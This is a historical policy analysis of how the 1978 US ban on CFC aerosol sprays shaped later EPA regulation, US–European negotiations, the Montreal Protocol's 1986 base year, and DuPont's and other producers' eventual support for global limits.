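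A negotiator in 1987 could have guessed from the replacement of CFCs in aerosols that other industries would also find substitutes. The guess would have been right, but the negotiator could not have proved it at the time. Benedick says that successful innovation in some fields gave governments the confidence to accept stronger controls in others, but he was describing the years after the Protocol. By then, governments could watch companies replace CFCs in difficult uses such as cleaning microchips, which was a far more relevant precedent than aerosols.

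## Why support for further US controls fell after 1980

In October 1980 EPA was planning to extend its limits on CFCs from sprays to refrigeration, foam and solvents. Four years later it had not adopted any of the new limits. If the aerosol ban was the main reason for this, it probably delayed a global agreement, because it weakened the country that later pushed hardest for one. But in those years scientists also cut their estimates of ozone loss by more than three-quarters, an administration that disliked regulation took office, and the economy fell into recession.

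### EPA's plan for the other uses

In November 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy 16.5 percent of the ozone layer, more than double its 1976 estimate. Half of that loss would come within thirty years, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). The Academy advised against waiting for more evidence and encouraged the United States to lead an international effort. Five months later Blum cited the Academy's work when announcing the proposed production freeze.

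In the plan it published on 7 October 1980, EPA leaned towards marketable permits, which, as Rabin noted, scholars had discussed at length but nobody had tested. The government would decide how much CFC companies could use in total and issue permits for that amount. A company that could replace its CFCs cheaply could then sell its permits to one that could not. For sprays, officials had decided product by product which uses were essential. That would have been much harder for the many uses of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents, and with permits the price would have determined which uses continued. But every user would have paid more for CFCs, including small firms with no substitute, and this gave them a reason to support the Alliance, formed that September.

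The October notice imposed no limits. EPA still had to propose a specific rule, take comments and adopt a final version, so a new administration could stop the plan by taking no further action.

The ban clearly did not convince EPA that the problem was solved, since the agency tried to go much further within two years. That attempt is weaker evidence of what the public thought, because under the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, EPA could hardly have ignored an estimate of 16.5 percent ozone depletion, even if voters cared little about it.

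### Why the depletion estimate rose and fell

Rowlands traces the Academy's estimates from the first major report to the mid-1980s. They match the changes in American policy fairly well.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual ozone loss | US policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 1976 | 6 to 7.5 percent | Agencies began work on the aerosol ban |
| November 1979 | 16.5 percent | EPA announced a freeze in April 1980 |
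| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent | The freeze had stalled |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent | EPA had adopted no further limits |

The 1976 figure was only the most likely value in a range from 2 to 20 percent. Maxwell and Briscoe give 2 to 4 percent for both of the later reports, but the 1982 estimate was higher. A United Nations committee also lowered its estimate, from 15 percent in 1979 to between 3 and 5 percent a few years later.

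The estimates changed mainly because chemists measured reactions in the laboratory more accurately. Ralph Cicerone explained the revisions in an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report (Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*). Chlorine destroys ozone only in its active forms, Cl and ClO. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is instead locked up in hydrogen chloride (HCl), which leaves ozone alone until a hydroxyl radical (OH) frees the chlorine:

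OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

After 1979, new measurements showed that several other reactions used up hydroxyl faster than chemists had thought. One of these was its reaction with nitric acid:

OH + HNO₃ → H₂O + NO₃

With less hydroxyl in the models, more of the chlorine below 30 kilometres, where most of the ozone is, stayed in compounds that do not destroy ozone, so the predicted loss fell. The revised models also agreed better with measurements of chlorine monoxide (ClO) at those heights.

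Cicerone wrote that, despite these revisions, the basic theory about CFCs had survived seven years of re-examination, and that there was "no serious doubt" that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at about 40 kilometres. The total loss was uncertain because extra ozone might form lower down and make up for some of it. The new calculations also depended on several compounds, such as chlorine nitrate, that nobody had yet detected in the atmosphere. Cicerone thought the estimate might well go up and down again.

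Officials still had to use the estimates they had. A common rule of thumb was that losing 1 percent of the ozone would let in 2 percent more ultraviolet light. By that rule, the expected increase in ultraviolet light fell from about 33 percent in 1979 to between 4 and 8 percent in 1984. The benefit of regulating refrigerators and foam had shrunk in proportion, without a matching fall in cost.

The lower estimates don't fully explain the fall in support, because the Academy's 1982 figure was about the same as its 1976 figure, which had been enough for the agencies to start work on a ban. But by 1982 the estimate had been falling for some time, so an official could reasonably wait to see whether it fell further. Giving up CFC sprays had also been cheap, whereas cutting the remaining uses of CFCs would be expensive.

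The fall in the estimates also makes it less likely that the agencies would have achieved more by waiting for a broader law. James Lovelock, the British scientist who first detected CFCs in the atmosphere, wrote in 1984 that politicians would probably not have legislated against the chemicals if they had known in 1975 what chemists had since learned. If he was right, an agency still preparing a rule on all uses in 1982 might have ended up with no rule, even on sprays.

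### The Reagan administration and the recession

When President Reagan took office in January 1981, the Academy's latest estimate was still 16.5 percent. Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first EPA head, called the ozone theory "highly controversial" and said that other countries' scientists would need more data before they accepted it as a basis for further rules. *Nature* quoted these remarks on 3 September 1981. The next day *Science* reported that Donald Heath of NASA had found signs of ozone loss in satellite measurements. They showed a decline of nearly 9 percent between 1971 and 1977 at about 40 kilometres, where the theory predicted the strongest effect. There is little ozone at that height, and scientists had doubts about how stable the satellite's instrument was, but the finding did not make the theory look weaker.

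Gorsuch had some scientific support, because the United Nations committee had lowered its estimate of ozone depletion to 10 percent in 1980 and to between 5 and 10 percent in 1981. But Rowlands reports that she dismissed depletion as just another environmental scare, which went well beyond what those figures justified.

EPA's staff kept working on the problem. In the spring of 1981 the agency asked the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, to review the latest evidence, especially on biological effects, and that October it gave the scientists extra time to consider an international assessment. According to the preface to the Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), EPA needed the review for a report that the law required it to send to Congress every two years. Although Congress could make EPA study the ozone layer, in practice the agency's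 leaders decided whether to regulate.

Reagan also made regulation harder in general. Soon after taking office he signed Executive Order 12291, which required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of any major new rule. According to EPA's summary in the *Federal Register* (1987), a rule was major if it was likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, sharply raise costs or prices for an industry, or significantly harm such things as employment or American companies' ability to compete with foreign ones. Palmer and Quinn's estimate of the cost of a freeze averages about $30 million a year, well below the first threshold. But a freeze that applied only to American producers could still have counted as major because of its effect on competition.

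CFC rules were likely to do badly in a cost-benefit analysis. According to one economist whom Rowlands cites, no studies at the time compared the damage from CFCs with the cost of limiting them. Some EPA work had to include minor items such as the price of replacing plastics that extra ultraviolet light would damage. The timing also weakened the case for the rules, because industry's costs would begin immediately while the benefits would come later, and economists discount future benefits. Preventing $100 of damage fifty years from now is worth about $23 today at a discount rate of 3 percent, but less than $1 at 10 percent.

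Yet the order can't have been decisive, because it was still in force in December 1987, when EPA proposed halving American consumption of the main CFCs to carry out the Montreal Protocol. By then the agency's leaders wanted a rule, and the treaty was going to bind foreign producers too.

The recession probably mattered less. Rowlands argues that politicians were more afraid of causing layoffs while the economy was weak, and the Alliance stressed the danger to small businesses. But the recession of 1974–75 had not prevented the campaign against CFC sprays, and it had encouraged companies to look for cheaper propellants. For refrigerants and solvents, which had no cheap replacements, a recession was more likely to discourage change. The later recession could have helped the Alliance persuade an administration that was already inclined to agree.

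The change of administration better explains why EPA's plan stopped in 1981, because the Academy had not yet lowered its estimate. By the time Gorsuch resigned in March 1983, the recession was over, but EPA still did not go back to the freeze, which is better explained by the low estimates of 1982 to 1984. Either the new administration or the low estimates might have been enough to delay a rule for a year or two, and together they covered most of the period from Reagan's inauguration to the Vienna Convention.

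### Countries that kept CFC sprays

If Americans stopped worrying because the ban had removed CFCs from their sprays, we might expect more concern in countries where CFC sprays stayed on sale. Britain is a useful comparison because its government was looking at similar science. In 1976 a British government report put the possible loss of ozone at 8 percent over a century, slightly more than the Academy's most likely figure that year, but treated the loss as insignificant. American agencies began preparing a ban.

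British officials did not become more worried when the estimates rose. Hans Kornberg, who chaired the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, said in 1977 that there was "certainly no need for panic". He said that, at worst, ten more years of production at the current rate would increase harmful ultraviolet light by about as much as moving from the north of Scotland to the south of England. In 1979, as the Academy was raising its estimate to 16.5 percent, another British government report found that scientists' understanding was still inadequate in many respects. In Jacobs's summary, the report considered such estimates "of doubtful significance".

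The European Community as a whole did little more. Its 1980 decision called for a 30 percent cut in CFC use in sprays from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. According to Benedick, European CFC sales for sprays had already fallen by more than 28 percent from their peak, so the target required almost no further reduction. In early 1985 two Belgian scientists still described the threat as distant and said there was time for more research.

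Keeping CFC sprays on sale was evidently not enough to make Britain worry about ozone. But Britain had never been as alarmed as the United States, so it had less concern to lose. A closer comparison would be a country that was just as alarmed as the United States in 1975 but did not ban sprays, and there is no clear example.

Reducing the use of CFC sprays did not make the governments of West Germany, Sweden, Norway and Canada lose interest in further controls. West German companies made most of the European cut in spray use, yet towards the end of the 1970s their government was pressing the rest of the Community for stronger rules. These four governments may have cared more about the environment to begin with, so the ban could still have reduced concern in the United States, where support for regulation was more divided.

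### When the press lost interest

Dialogue Earth reports that news coverage was low by 1977, too early for either the 1978 ban or the lower estimates to have caused it. The Academy's estimate was then about to double, and if the lower estimates had calmed the public, coverage should have dropped after 1979.

The voluntary switch away from CFC sprays, or the boredom that Downs describes, probably explains more of the fall in interest than the ban does. Still, these figures are too coarse to rule out an effect of the ban. The agencies had begun work on their rules in late 1976, so news of a coming ban could have reassured people before any rule existed. The Academy's report of September 1976 was also confusing. The *New York Times* headline presented the scientists as backing new curbs on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* presented them as opposing a ban. Monthly counts for American newspapers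 from 1974 to 1980 would be needed to tell whether interest fell before or after these events.

CFCs returned to the news in October 1980, which shows that the subject could still be revived after the ban and that official action could attract coverage as well as respond to it. Once the administration let the plan lapse, reporters had no new rule to write about. The change in policy may therefore have caused some of the lack of press coverage in the early 1980s.

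### Falling production as good news

The ban plausibly weakened the case for further rules by helping to reduce CFC production, which fell in Western countries between 1976 and 1981. Lower production and a lower estimate of ozone depletion both seemed to show that the problem was shrinking, and officials could easily find the two together. For example, a 1979 report from UNEP's ozone committee included world production and release figures that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had supplied.

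However, the double counting that Rowlands describes can't have been large, because lower production did not cause the main fall in the estimates. The calculations that Cicerone charts from 1974 to 1981 all assume that the world keeps releasing CFCs at the 1975 rate, so the aerosol ban did not affect them. These estimates fell only because the chemistry was revised, so an official could fairly count the fall in production separately.

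Even if scientists had updated their emissions figures every year, the ban would have lowered their estimates of ozone loss only modestly. EPA counted 300 million pounds of CFCs from American sprays in 1977, about 16 percent of world production, which Blum put at about 1,927 million pounds. The ban could have removed at most that share. If eventual ozone loss is roughly proportional to emissions, that would have lowered an estimate of 16.5 percent to about 14 percent. The Academy's 1982 estimate was much lower, between 5 and 9 percent.

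The ban could have had a larger effect on forecasts that allowed production to grow. Haas (1992) notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that the models were extremely sensitive to the growth rate. Forecasts that assumed growth of 2.5 percent a year gave health effects 90 percent greater than those that assumed 1.2 percent. Anyone choosing a growth rate in the early 1980s would have looked at recent production, which the ban had helped to reduce.

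Recent production was a poor guide to future production because companies could eliminate CFC sprays only once. Suppose a hypothetical country uses 30 units of CFCs in sprays and 70 in everything else, and the other uses grow by 4 percent a year. If it phases out the sprays over five years, total use falls from 100 to about 85, and the market appears to be shrinking. Five years later, total use is about 104. American consumption had recovered in a similar way by 1985.

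The ban had much less influence than the chemical revisions or the change of administration. The revisions lowered the estimate of ozone loss by far more than the ban could have, and the new administration halted EPA's plan while the Academy's estimate was still at its highest. The ban probably made the problem look smaller than it was for several years, and it may have made officials more willing to wait.

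## How the ban shaped the negotiations between the United States and Europe

Governments began drafting an ozone treaty in Stockholm in January 1982. By then the United States had given up most of its CFC sprays while the EC had kept most of its own, so almost any limit would burden one more than the other. Until 1986, each side argued for a limit that it already met.

### Why the EC did not copy the American ban

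A spray ban would have reduced European producers' sales by a larger share than American producers' sales. In 1976, sprays accounted for 73 percent of the EC's sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main CFCs, compared with 48 percent in the United States.

European producers were also less able to absorb lost sales. Rowlands notes that their plants ran at about two-thirds of capacity, while American plants ran at nearly full capacity. Much of a chemical plant's cost is fixed, so falling output would probably have pushed European companies into losses sooner. They also depended more on customers abroad. In 1986 the EC made about 372,000 tonnes of the two CFCs and exported 111,000 tonnes, or 30 percent. These figures come from *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), the Pacific Northwest Laboratory's report for the US Department of Energy.

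The companies had considerable influence over policy. Benedick recalls that executives often served on official European delegations, and that the Americans once found an EC instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Benedick was negotiating against these governments and may have judged them too harshly, but Rowlands also reports that the British government softened its position only after ICI had.

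Britain and France distrusted American motives as well. In the early 1970s the ozone debate had been about supersonic airliners, which some scientists thought would damage the ozone layer. The United States had shelved Boeing's supersonic airliner and gave Concorde only limited landing rights, so British and French officials suspected it of protecting its aircraft industry. When American concern moved to CFCs, they saw this as another way of attacking Concorde.

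These reasons all predate March 1978, so the ban did not create European opposition, but it may have strengthened that opposition by increasing Europe's share of the market. In 1974 the United States made 44 percent of the world's reported CFCs and western Europe made 32 percent. By 1986 the EC made half of the reported output of the two main CFCs and the United States made less than a third, so the government bloc most opposed to controls also had the most to lose from them. The 1974 and 1986 figures cover slightly different chemicals, but *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello 2019) also dates the EC's lead from the American ban.

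The EC's decision of March 1980 required a 30 percent cut in the use of CFCs in sprays and barred new capacity for making the two main CFCs. Neither measure required much change, because the EC had nearly made the cut already and producers had idle plants. In its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991*, the Council of the European Communities described the EC's early controls as "of limited effect".

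### Two plans, 1983 to 1985

In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed adding controls on CFCs to the treaty. By October 1984 Canada and the United States had joined them in supporting a single draft to cut CFCs in sprays by 80 percent within four years. These countries formed the core of the Toronto Group.

Some delegates complained that this was too fast. Another replied that his own country had gone faster without harm, according to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work at the First Part* (1984), which does not name the countries. One delegate used the American experience to argue against the proposal. ICF's study had shown that substitutes saved money, he reasoned, so market forces might remove CFCs from sprays without a treaty. Others answered that markets did not work so automatically.

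In January 1985 Canada, speaking for six countries, presented a plan with four options. Each government would choose one:

- cut the CFCs it used in sprays or exported for them by 80 percent
- ban CFCs in sprays, except for essential uses
- cut the CFCs in sprays by 70 percent and stop adding production capacity
- cut total CFC use by 20 percent.

The plan measured the percentages from each country's year of highest use, so a country that had already given up CFC sprays could choose one of the spray options and do nothing more. The American delegate presented this as a merit, saying the plan would "reward past action by Governments", according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985).

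The EC proposed a 30 percent cut in CFC use in sprays from a reference year (1976 for the EC) and a cap on production at existing capacity. It had adopted both measures in 1980. European plants were running at about 65 percent of capacity, so the cap would have let their output rise by 55 percent. American plants had little spare capacity, so the same cap would have allowed little growth in their output.

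The Toronto Group's plan would have been expensive for Europe. The EC used about 136,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in sprays in 1986. If that was roughly 70 percent of its peak use, as the 1980 target implies, an 80 percent cut from that peak would have removed about 97,000 more tonnes a year, or about a quarter of what European producers made.

| Plan | What it would have cost the United States | What it would have cost the EC |
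|---|---|---|
| Toronto Group: cut spray use by 80 percent | Nothing new | Roughly 97,000 tonnes a year of further cuts |
| EC: cut spray use by 30 percent and cap capacity | Little room for other uses to grow | Nothing new, with room to raise output by 55 percent |

Each side had a good argument against the other's plan. In its 1985 paper *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons*, the European Commission objected that limits on sprays ignored the uses that were growing. Between 1976 and 1983, reported sales of the two CFCs for sprays fell from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes, while sales for all other uses rose from 318,000 to 433,000 tonnes. If the other uses kept growing by 3 percent a year, total production would triple before 2030 even if spray use stayed at its 1983 level. At the same growth rate, eliminating all remaining CFC sprays would have delayed this by only about four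 years. American experience supported the objection, because by 1985 growth in other uses had cancelled the ban's effect on total consumption.

The American delegate answered that the EC's cap was so high that irreparable damage might occur before the cap had any effect. The Commission itself calculated that European producers could keep expanding at recent rates until about 2000 before reaching the cap. After that, countries would have to restrict uses harder to replace than sprays.

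The science gave some support to the EC. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, told delegates in October 1984 that the models predicted no loss of total ozone for several decades if other gases kept increasing as they had. But sustained growth in CFCs of more than about 3 percent a year could make ozone fall abruptly, and only a limit on total production would reliably prevent that. A cap close to current output, combined with a cut in sprays, would have answered both objections but required concessions from both sides.

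### Why Vienna ended without limits

The working group could not choose between the plans, so it sent both to the Vienna conference as alternative texts. On 27 February 1985, three weeks before the conference opened, the Commission dismissed the Toronto Group's plan as "a multi-option to disaster".

At Vienna an informal group of negotiators wrote a compromise, UNEP's *Revised Draft Resolution on a Protocol Concerning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985). It urged governments to control their CFC emissions "by any means at their disposal", including limits on production or use, until a protocol came into force. The United States could say it was already doing this through its ban, and the EC through its cap. The conference adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs, and a resolution calling for a protocol.

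Neither side was under much pressure to give way. Nobody had measured a clear fall in total ozone, and the British Antarctic Survey did not publish its findings until May. Tolba reminded the delegates that sprays had accounted for all of the fall in CFC use since 1976 and that other uses had grown by 36 percent. The title of the UNEP speech, *Facing a Distant Threat*, suggests that the problem did not seem urgent.

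### Whether the ban caused the deadlock

The ban made a limit on sprays the obvious thing for the United States to propose. The limit would require no new rules at home, and Rowlands points out that a worldwide ban might open export markets for American companies that already made alternatives. An administration that disliked regulation could easily support such a plan. But the Europeans could see that the Americans were offering no new cuts of their own, and the Commission called the plan "commercially inequitable". Many Europeans thought that the United States wanted to capture their market, which would have been harder to believe if American companies had faced cuts too.

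In 1980, EPA proposed freezing CFC production for all uses, so the ban had not limited US policy to sprays. The United States gave up that position because the Reagan administration let EPA's plan lapse. The US government could hardly ask other countries to regulate CFCs in refrigerators and foam when it would not do so at home. The focus on sprays therefore owed at least as much to the change of administration as to the ban. It was also not purely American, since the Nordic countries had been the first to propose controls in these talks.

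The EC also refused the option of a 20 percent cut in total use, the same size as the first cut it accepted in 1987. It may have been unwilling to accept any real reduction in 1985, but a European government might also have refused simply because the bargain was unfair, since the EC would have made cuts while the United States chose a spray option and made none.

The EC's timetable is better evidence that a different American offer would have failed. In late 1985 the Commission proposed to put off a full re-examination of its CFC policy until the second half of 1986 (*Annexes to COM(1985)644*, 1985). Britain and France did not change their positions until the summer of 1987, well after the United States had stopped insisting on controls on sprays. The ban probably made the early talks less productive and may have delayed an agreement by several months. It probably did not prevent an agreement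 on limits at Vienna, because the EC was not ready to accept costly limits.

### How the American position changed in 1986

A workshop in Rome in May 1986 was meant to settle basic questions, such as whether substitutes for CFCs were available. It ended in bad temper, with the Americans and their allies still wanting controls on sprays and the Europeans still willing to discuss only a cap on production.

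That summer a committee of Reagan's cabinet, the Domestic Policy Council, began working on the American position. According to Militello, officials dropped the worldwide ban that the United States had proposed in 1985 because they expected most countries to refuse it. They decided instead to seek a limit on total emissions and let the market determine which products would change. They also had evidence that other chemicals mattered, including halons and CFC-113 (a solvent used to clean electronics), and a ban on sprays would have done little about either.

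The US government was also finding it harder to avoid new rules at home, because the Natural Resources Defense Council had sued EPA and the agency was under an order to regulate CFC emissions. If American companies were going to face limits on refrigerants and foam anyway, the government gave up less by offering the same limits in the negotiations. The Alliance ended its opposition that September, which removed another obstacle.

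At a second workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, in early September, the discussion moved from particular products to an overall limit on CFCs. Rowlands writes that this delighted the European delegations, who afterwards seemed less preoccupied with the idea of an American plot to win market share. But when the Alliance changed its position later that month, some European industrialists concluded that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted to sell them in Europe.

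In November, the State Department set out its new position, calling for a freeze at 1986 levels followed by cuts of 20, 50 and 90 percent, with the dates left to negotiation. The United States had adopted the European principle of limiting the total but wanted the limit to fall far below current production. It was also now proposing cuts that it would have to make itself.

Militello argues that the Protocol exported a level of protection that the United States already enforced. This description fits the American proposals of 1984 and 1985. But no American rule yet limited CFCs in refrigeration, foam or solvents, so the controls the United States was seeking by November 1986 would have been new for every country, including the United States.

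### How the final text met both sides

The EC avoided a ban on any product, and each government could decide which uses to reduce. The United States obtained real cuts instead of a cap that would not take effect for years. The final cut of 50 percent was well below the 90 percent the United States had proposed, but far more than the EC had been willing to consider at Vienna.

The EC also wanted the agreement to limit only CFC production, while the United States wanted it to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this part of the text for the United States, explained in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that the European version would have favoured exporters. If the EC had to halve its 1986 production, it would still make about 186,000 tonnes. By ending its exports, it could use that to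 meet 72 percent of its own needs, while its foreign customers would lose their supply. If exports were about 40 percent of European production, as Reinstein remembered, rather than the EC's own figure of 30 percent, the advantage would have been larger.

Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission decided that the only solution was to limit both production and consumption. Neither could propose this because their instructions were to hold to opposite positions, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do so. Reinstein says the Europeans accepted the proposal fairly easily. EPA objected, and Reinstein overrode it only during the final session in Montreal. The production limits were slightly looser than the consumption limits. Rowlands says the Europeans had insisted on this difference to protect their exports.

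The text helped European producers in other ways. The EC could meet its consumption limit as a bloc, so one member could use more if another used less. Companies could also transfer production rights between countries. This mattered because the industry had so much spare capacity, and transfers allowed companies to close some plants and keep the others busy.

European governments became more willing to accept cuts during 1987. According to UNEP, Lang, chairing one of that year's sessions, said that delegates had shown "increased flexibility" at the previous one. Britain and France then became more willing to accept cuts in the summer. Fear that the United States would restrict trade with countries outside an agreement contributed to the change.

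### The 1986 base year

The Protocol measured every cut from 1986 levels. Militello says negotiators chose that year to prevent cheating. The year had already ended when governments signed, so companies could not raise their output to gain a larger allowance. The concern had some basis, since reported world production of the two main CFCs rose by nearly 8 percent in 1987.

But the Protocol measured cuts from 1986, so countries got no credit for earlier reductions. The Toronto Group's plan had rewarded the American ban by counting from the year of highest use. Now a country that had given up CFC sprays in 1979 had to make the same percentage cut as one that still used them. McDonald noted that the other countries could start by cutting sprays, which the United States had already done.

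Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries, Early and Late, each use 100 units of CFCs in the base year. Early has already banned CFC sprays, so it uses all 100 units in refrigeration, foam and solvents. Late uses 50 units in sprays and 50 in everything else. Each unit cut costs 1 if it comes from sprays and 5 if it comes from any other use, and each country makes its cheapest cuts first.

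| Rule | Cost to Early | Cost to Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cut spray use by 80 percent | 0 | 40 |
| Cut total use by 20 percent | 100 | 20 |
| Cut total use by 50 percent | 250 | 50 |
| End all use | 500 | 300 |

A 20 percent cut costs Early five times as much as Late, although both give up 20 units. If Early used 130 units in the year before its ban, and the treaty measured cuts from that year, a 20 percent cut would allow it 104 units. Early now uses 100, so it would not have to cut anything.

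The United States would have gained less than Early from an older base year. Its CFC consumption had recovered by 1985, so it would have needed to make cuts even if the treaty had measured them from the early 1970s. Its larger disadvantage was that it had already made its cheapest cut. By 1988 sprays accounted for only 4 percent of American CFC use, compared with 45 percent in Europe. Even if the United States had given up its exempted sprays, most of a 20 percent cut would have had to come from refrigeration, foam and solvents.

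In 1986 sprays accounted for 52.6 percent of the EC's use of the two main CFCs. The EC could have cut its total use by 20 percent by giving up fewer than two-fifths of its CFC sprays, and by half by giving up nearly all of them. After the Protocol, the EC did turn to sprays first, reaching a voluntary agreement with aerosol makers to reduce their use of CFCs by 90 percent by the end of 1990. Measured from 1986, that would cut the EC's total use of the two main CFCs by about 47 percent, more than seven years before the Protocol required a 50 percent cut. The Protocol also covered three other CFCs, including CFC-113, so giving up CFC sprays would contribute slightly less to the required cuts than these figures suggest.

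The same rule that penalised the United States made the treaty easier for Europe to accept. In the example, Late pays 20 for a 20 percent cut in total use, compared with 40 under the rule on sprays. Its competitor also has to pay, unlike under the earlier plan. European producers would also have several more years to find substitutes for refrigerants and foam, while their American rivals already had to replace them. Rowlands writes that the Europeans recognised the American disadvantage, but quotes no official who gave it as a reason for signing. This disadvantage cannot have been enough to persuade Britain and France, which held out for months after the United States proposed uniform cuts.

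The American penalty was mainly a matter of timing. Once governments agreed to end CFC production, Europe would have to replace its refrigerants and solvents too. In the example, Late's total cost then rises to more than half of Early's. American companies and consumers had also been saving money with cheaper propellants since the 1970s, while many European sprays still used CFCs.

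## Why American CFC producers came to support global controls

American CFC producers had lost most of their spray business by 1979, but they held out against new limits on the chemicals for another seven years. In September 1980 they and American users of CFCs formed the Alliance to resist such limits, and in September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would accept a worldwide limit. People who think the aerosol ban helped the Montreal Protocol often say that the producers changed their position because, having lost their spray business, they wanted their European rivals to face the same rules. That does not by itself explain the seven-year delay.

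### What the ban cost the producers

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. S. C. Johnson and other companies began to abandon CFC sprays in 1975, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The collapse of the American spray market left producers with more capacity than they needed. For more than a decade they could raise prices no faster than inflation, and DuPont's cost-cutting did not restore its profits. Meanwhile, ICI and Atochem kept selling CFCs to European spray makers.

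Maxwell and Briscoe write that American manufacturers lost "an estimated 20% of the global market" because of the ban, but they don't say who made the estimate. The figure covers all the American producers, not just DuPont, and probably measures lost sales, since American sprays used roughly a fifth of the world's CFCs in 1974. It can't mean that European companies captured a fifth of the world's sales, because most of the American spray makers that gave up CFCs bought hydrocarbons instead. A loss of that size would have cut the American share of world production from 44 percent to 30 percent (24 tonnes out of every 80, instead of 44 out of every 100), even if no foreign producer had sold any more.

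The ban caused at most three-fifths of this loss, or about 12 percent of the 1974 world market. CFC releases from American sprays had already fallen by about two-fifths between 1973 and 1977, before any federal limit took effect.

By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and American plants were running at nearly full capacity again. Prices stayed low, which may have given producers less reason to defend CFCs. But CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, so low profits don't explain why producers changed their position in 1986 rather than in 1980 or 1983.

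### DuPont's search for substitutes

DuPont spent about $70 million researching CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. By the end of the decade its scientists had identified several candidates, but the company considered them all too toxic or too expensive. It stopped the work at the start of the 1980s. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that substitutes "could never hope to compete" while customers could still buy cheaper CFCs. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* says the company stopped because it knew it would face no political pressure under Reagan. The two explanations are compatible, because only regulation would have made customers pay more for a substitute.

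Some Europeans suspected that DuPont had secretly kept working on alternatives to CFCs, but DeSombre (2000) writes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that all the evidence suggests the industry had stopped. Her sources are Benedick and Alan Miller, a lawyer who had pressed EPA on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) to regulate CFCs. Neither had much reason to protect DuPont's reputation. As late as 1986, the Alliance said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future.

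The ban may have given DuPont a reason to prefer slow, predictable limits on CFCs, though not necessarily global ones. DuPont had hoped to sell spray makers a propellant that did less harm to ozone, but Maxwell and Briscoe say the market and the regulators moved too fast for the company to bring one out. DeSombre, by contrast, credits DuPont with introducing propellants without CFCs. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right, DuPont had seen that a sudden restriction could drive its customers to other suppliers.

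### Why past losses were not enough

A company deciding whether to support a treaty has to compare what it would lose with the treaty and without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that limits in the United States alone would cost a producer 10, worldwide limits would cost it 4, and no limits would cost it nothing. Suppose also that its support would decide whether there was a treaty. Opposing the treaty would cost it 1 on average if it saw a 10 percent chance of American limits, and 7 if it saw a 70 percent chance. Supporting the treaty would cost it 4, so it should do so once it thinks the chance of American limits is above 40 percent.

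This calculation does not include the sales the producer lost years earlier. Those losses matter only if they change one of the numbers it does include, for example by making new American limits seem more likely or more expensive.

A producer might still have wanted its rivals to suffer the same loss. The Toronto Group's plan of 1984 and 1985 would have suited that aim well, because it would have restricted CFC sprays in Europe and required nothing new of the United States. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not describe the company campaigning for the plan.

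The threat of domestic rules does not by itself explain why the producers came to support global controls when they did, either. In 1980 EPA was openly planning to limit every major use of CFCs, and the producers responded by organising against the plan.

| Period | Prospect of new American limits | DuPont's research on substitutes | Producers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | High | About $70 million spent | Opposed restrictions |
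| 1980 | High until the November election | Ending | Formed the Alliance to resist |
| 1981–85 | Low, then rising after a lawsuit | Stopped | Opposed new limits |
| 1986 | High, with a court deadline | Resumed | Accepted a global limit on growth |
| 1988 | Limits agreed under the Protocol | More than $30 million that year | DuPont chose to end production |

The producers' situation changed in at least two ways between 1980 and 1986. In 1980 they could reasonably hope to defeat EPA's plan, and they soon did. They also had no treaty negotiations to turn to, since governments did not begin drafting a treaty until 1982. By the summer of 1986 a court had set EPA a deadline, and governments were already discussing a protocol.

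### The lawsuit against EPA

NRDC remained interested in CFCs after the ban. Miller told a Senate committee in 1981 that waiting ten years would be costly, according to Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*. NRDC sued EPA in November 1984.

NRDC's lawsuit relied on an October 1980 statement in which EPA described continued CFC emissions as a significant and increasing threat to human health. NRDC argued that this statement obliged EPA to regulate the emissions under the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Two State Department lawyers explained the case to American diplomats (Colson and Kennedy, 1987, in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*).

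The Alliance joined the case as a defendant in March 1985. When EPA and NRDC agreed on a timetable that December, the Alliance neither supported nor opposed it. Kennedy thought the Alliance might not have wanted to concede that the schedule left enough time for a sound decision. On 17 May 1986 the judge approved the settlement. EPA had to propose rules by 1 May 1987, or explain why it proposed none, and make a final decision by 1 November. The court later extended these deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988.

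The court ordered EPA only to decide whether to regulate CFCs, though some accounts say it ordered regulation. In July 1986 Kennedy pointed out that the agency could still choose to do nothing. NRDC could then challenge that choice in an appeals court, which would ask whether EPA had considered the relevant facts and drawn a reasonable conclusion from them. That standard usually favours an agency, but in June 1987 Colson and Kennedy judged that, after EPA's statements about the danger, a decision to take no action "would not be sustained".

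The lawsuit gave the producers a much stronger reason to expect new rules than public opinion did. It required only a law, a record of what EPA had said and a group willing to sue. The aerosol ban left all three in place, even if it had made most Americans lose interest in ozone.

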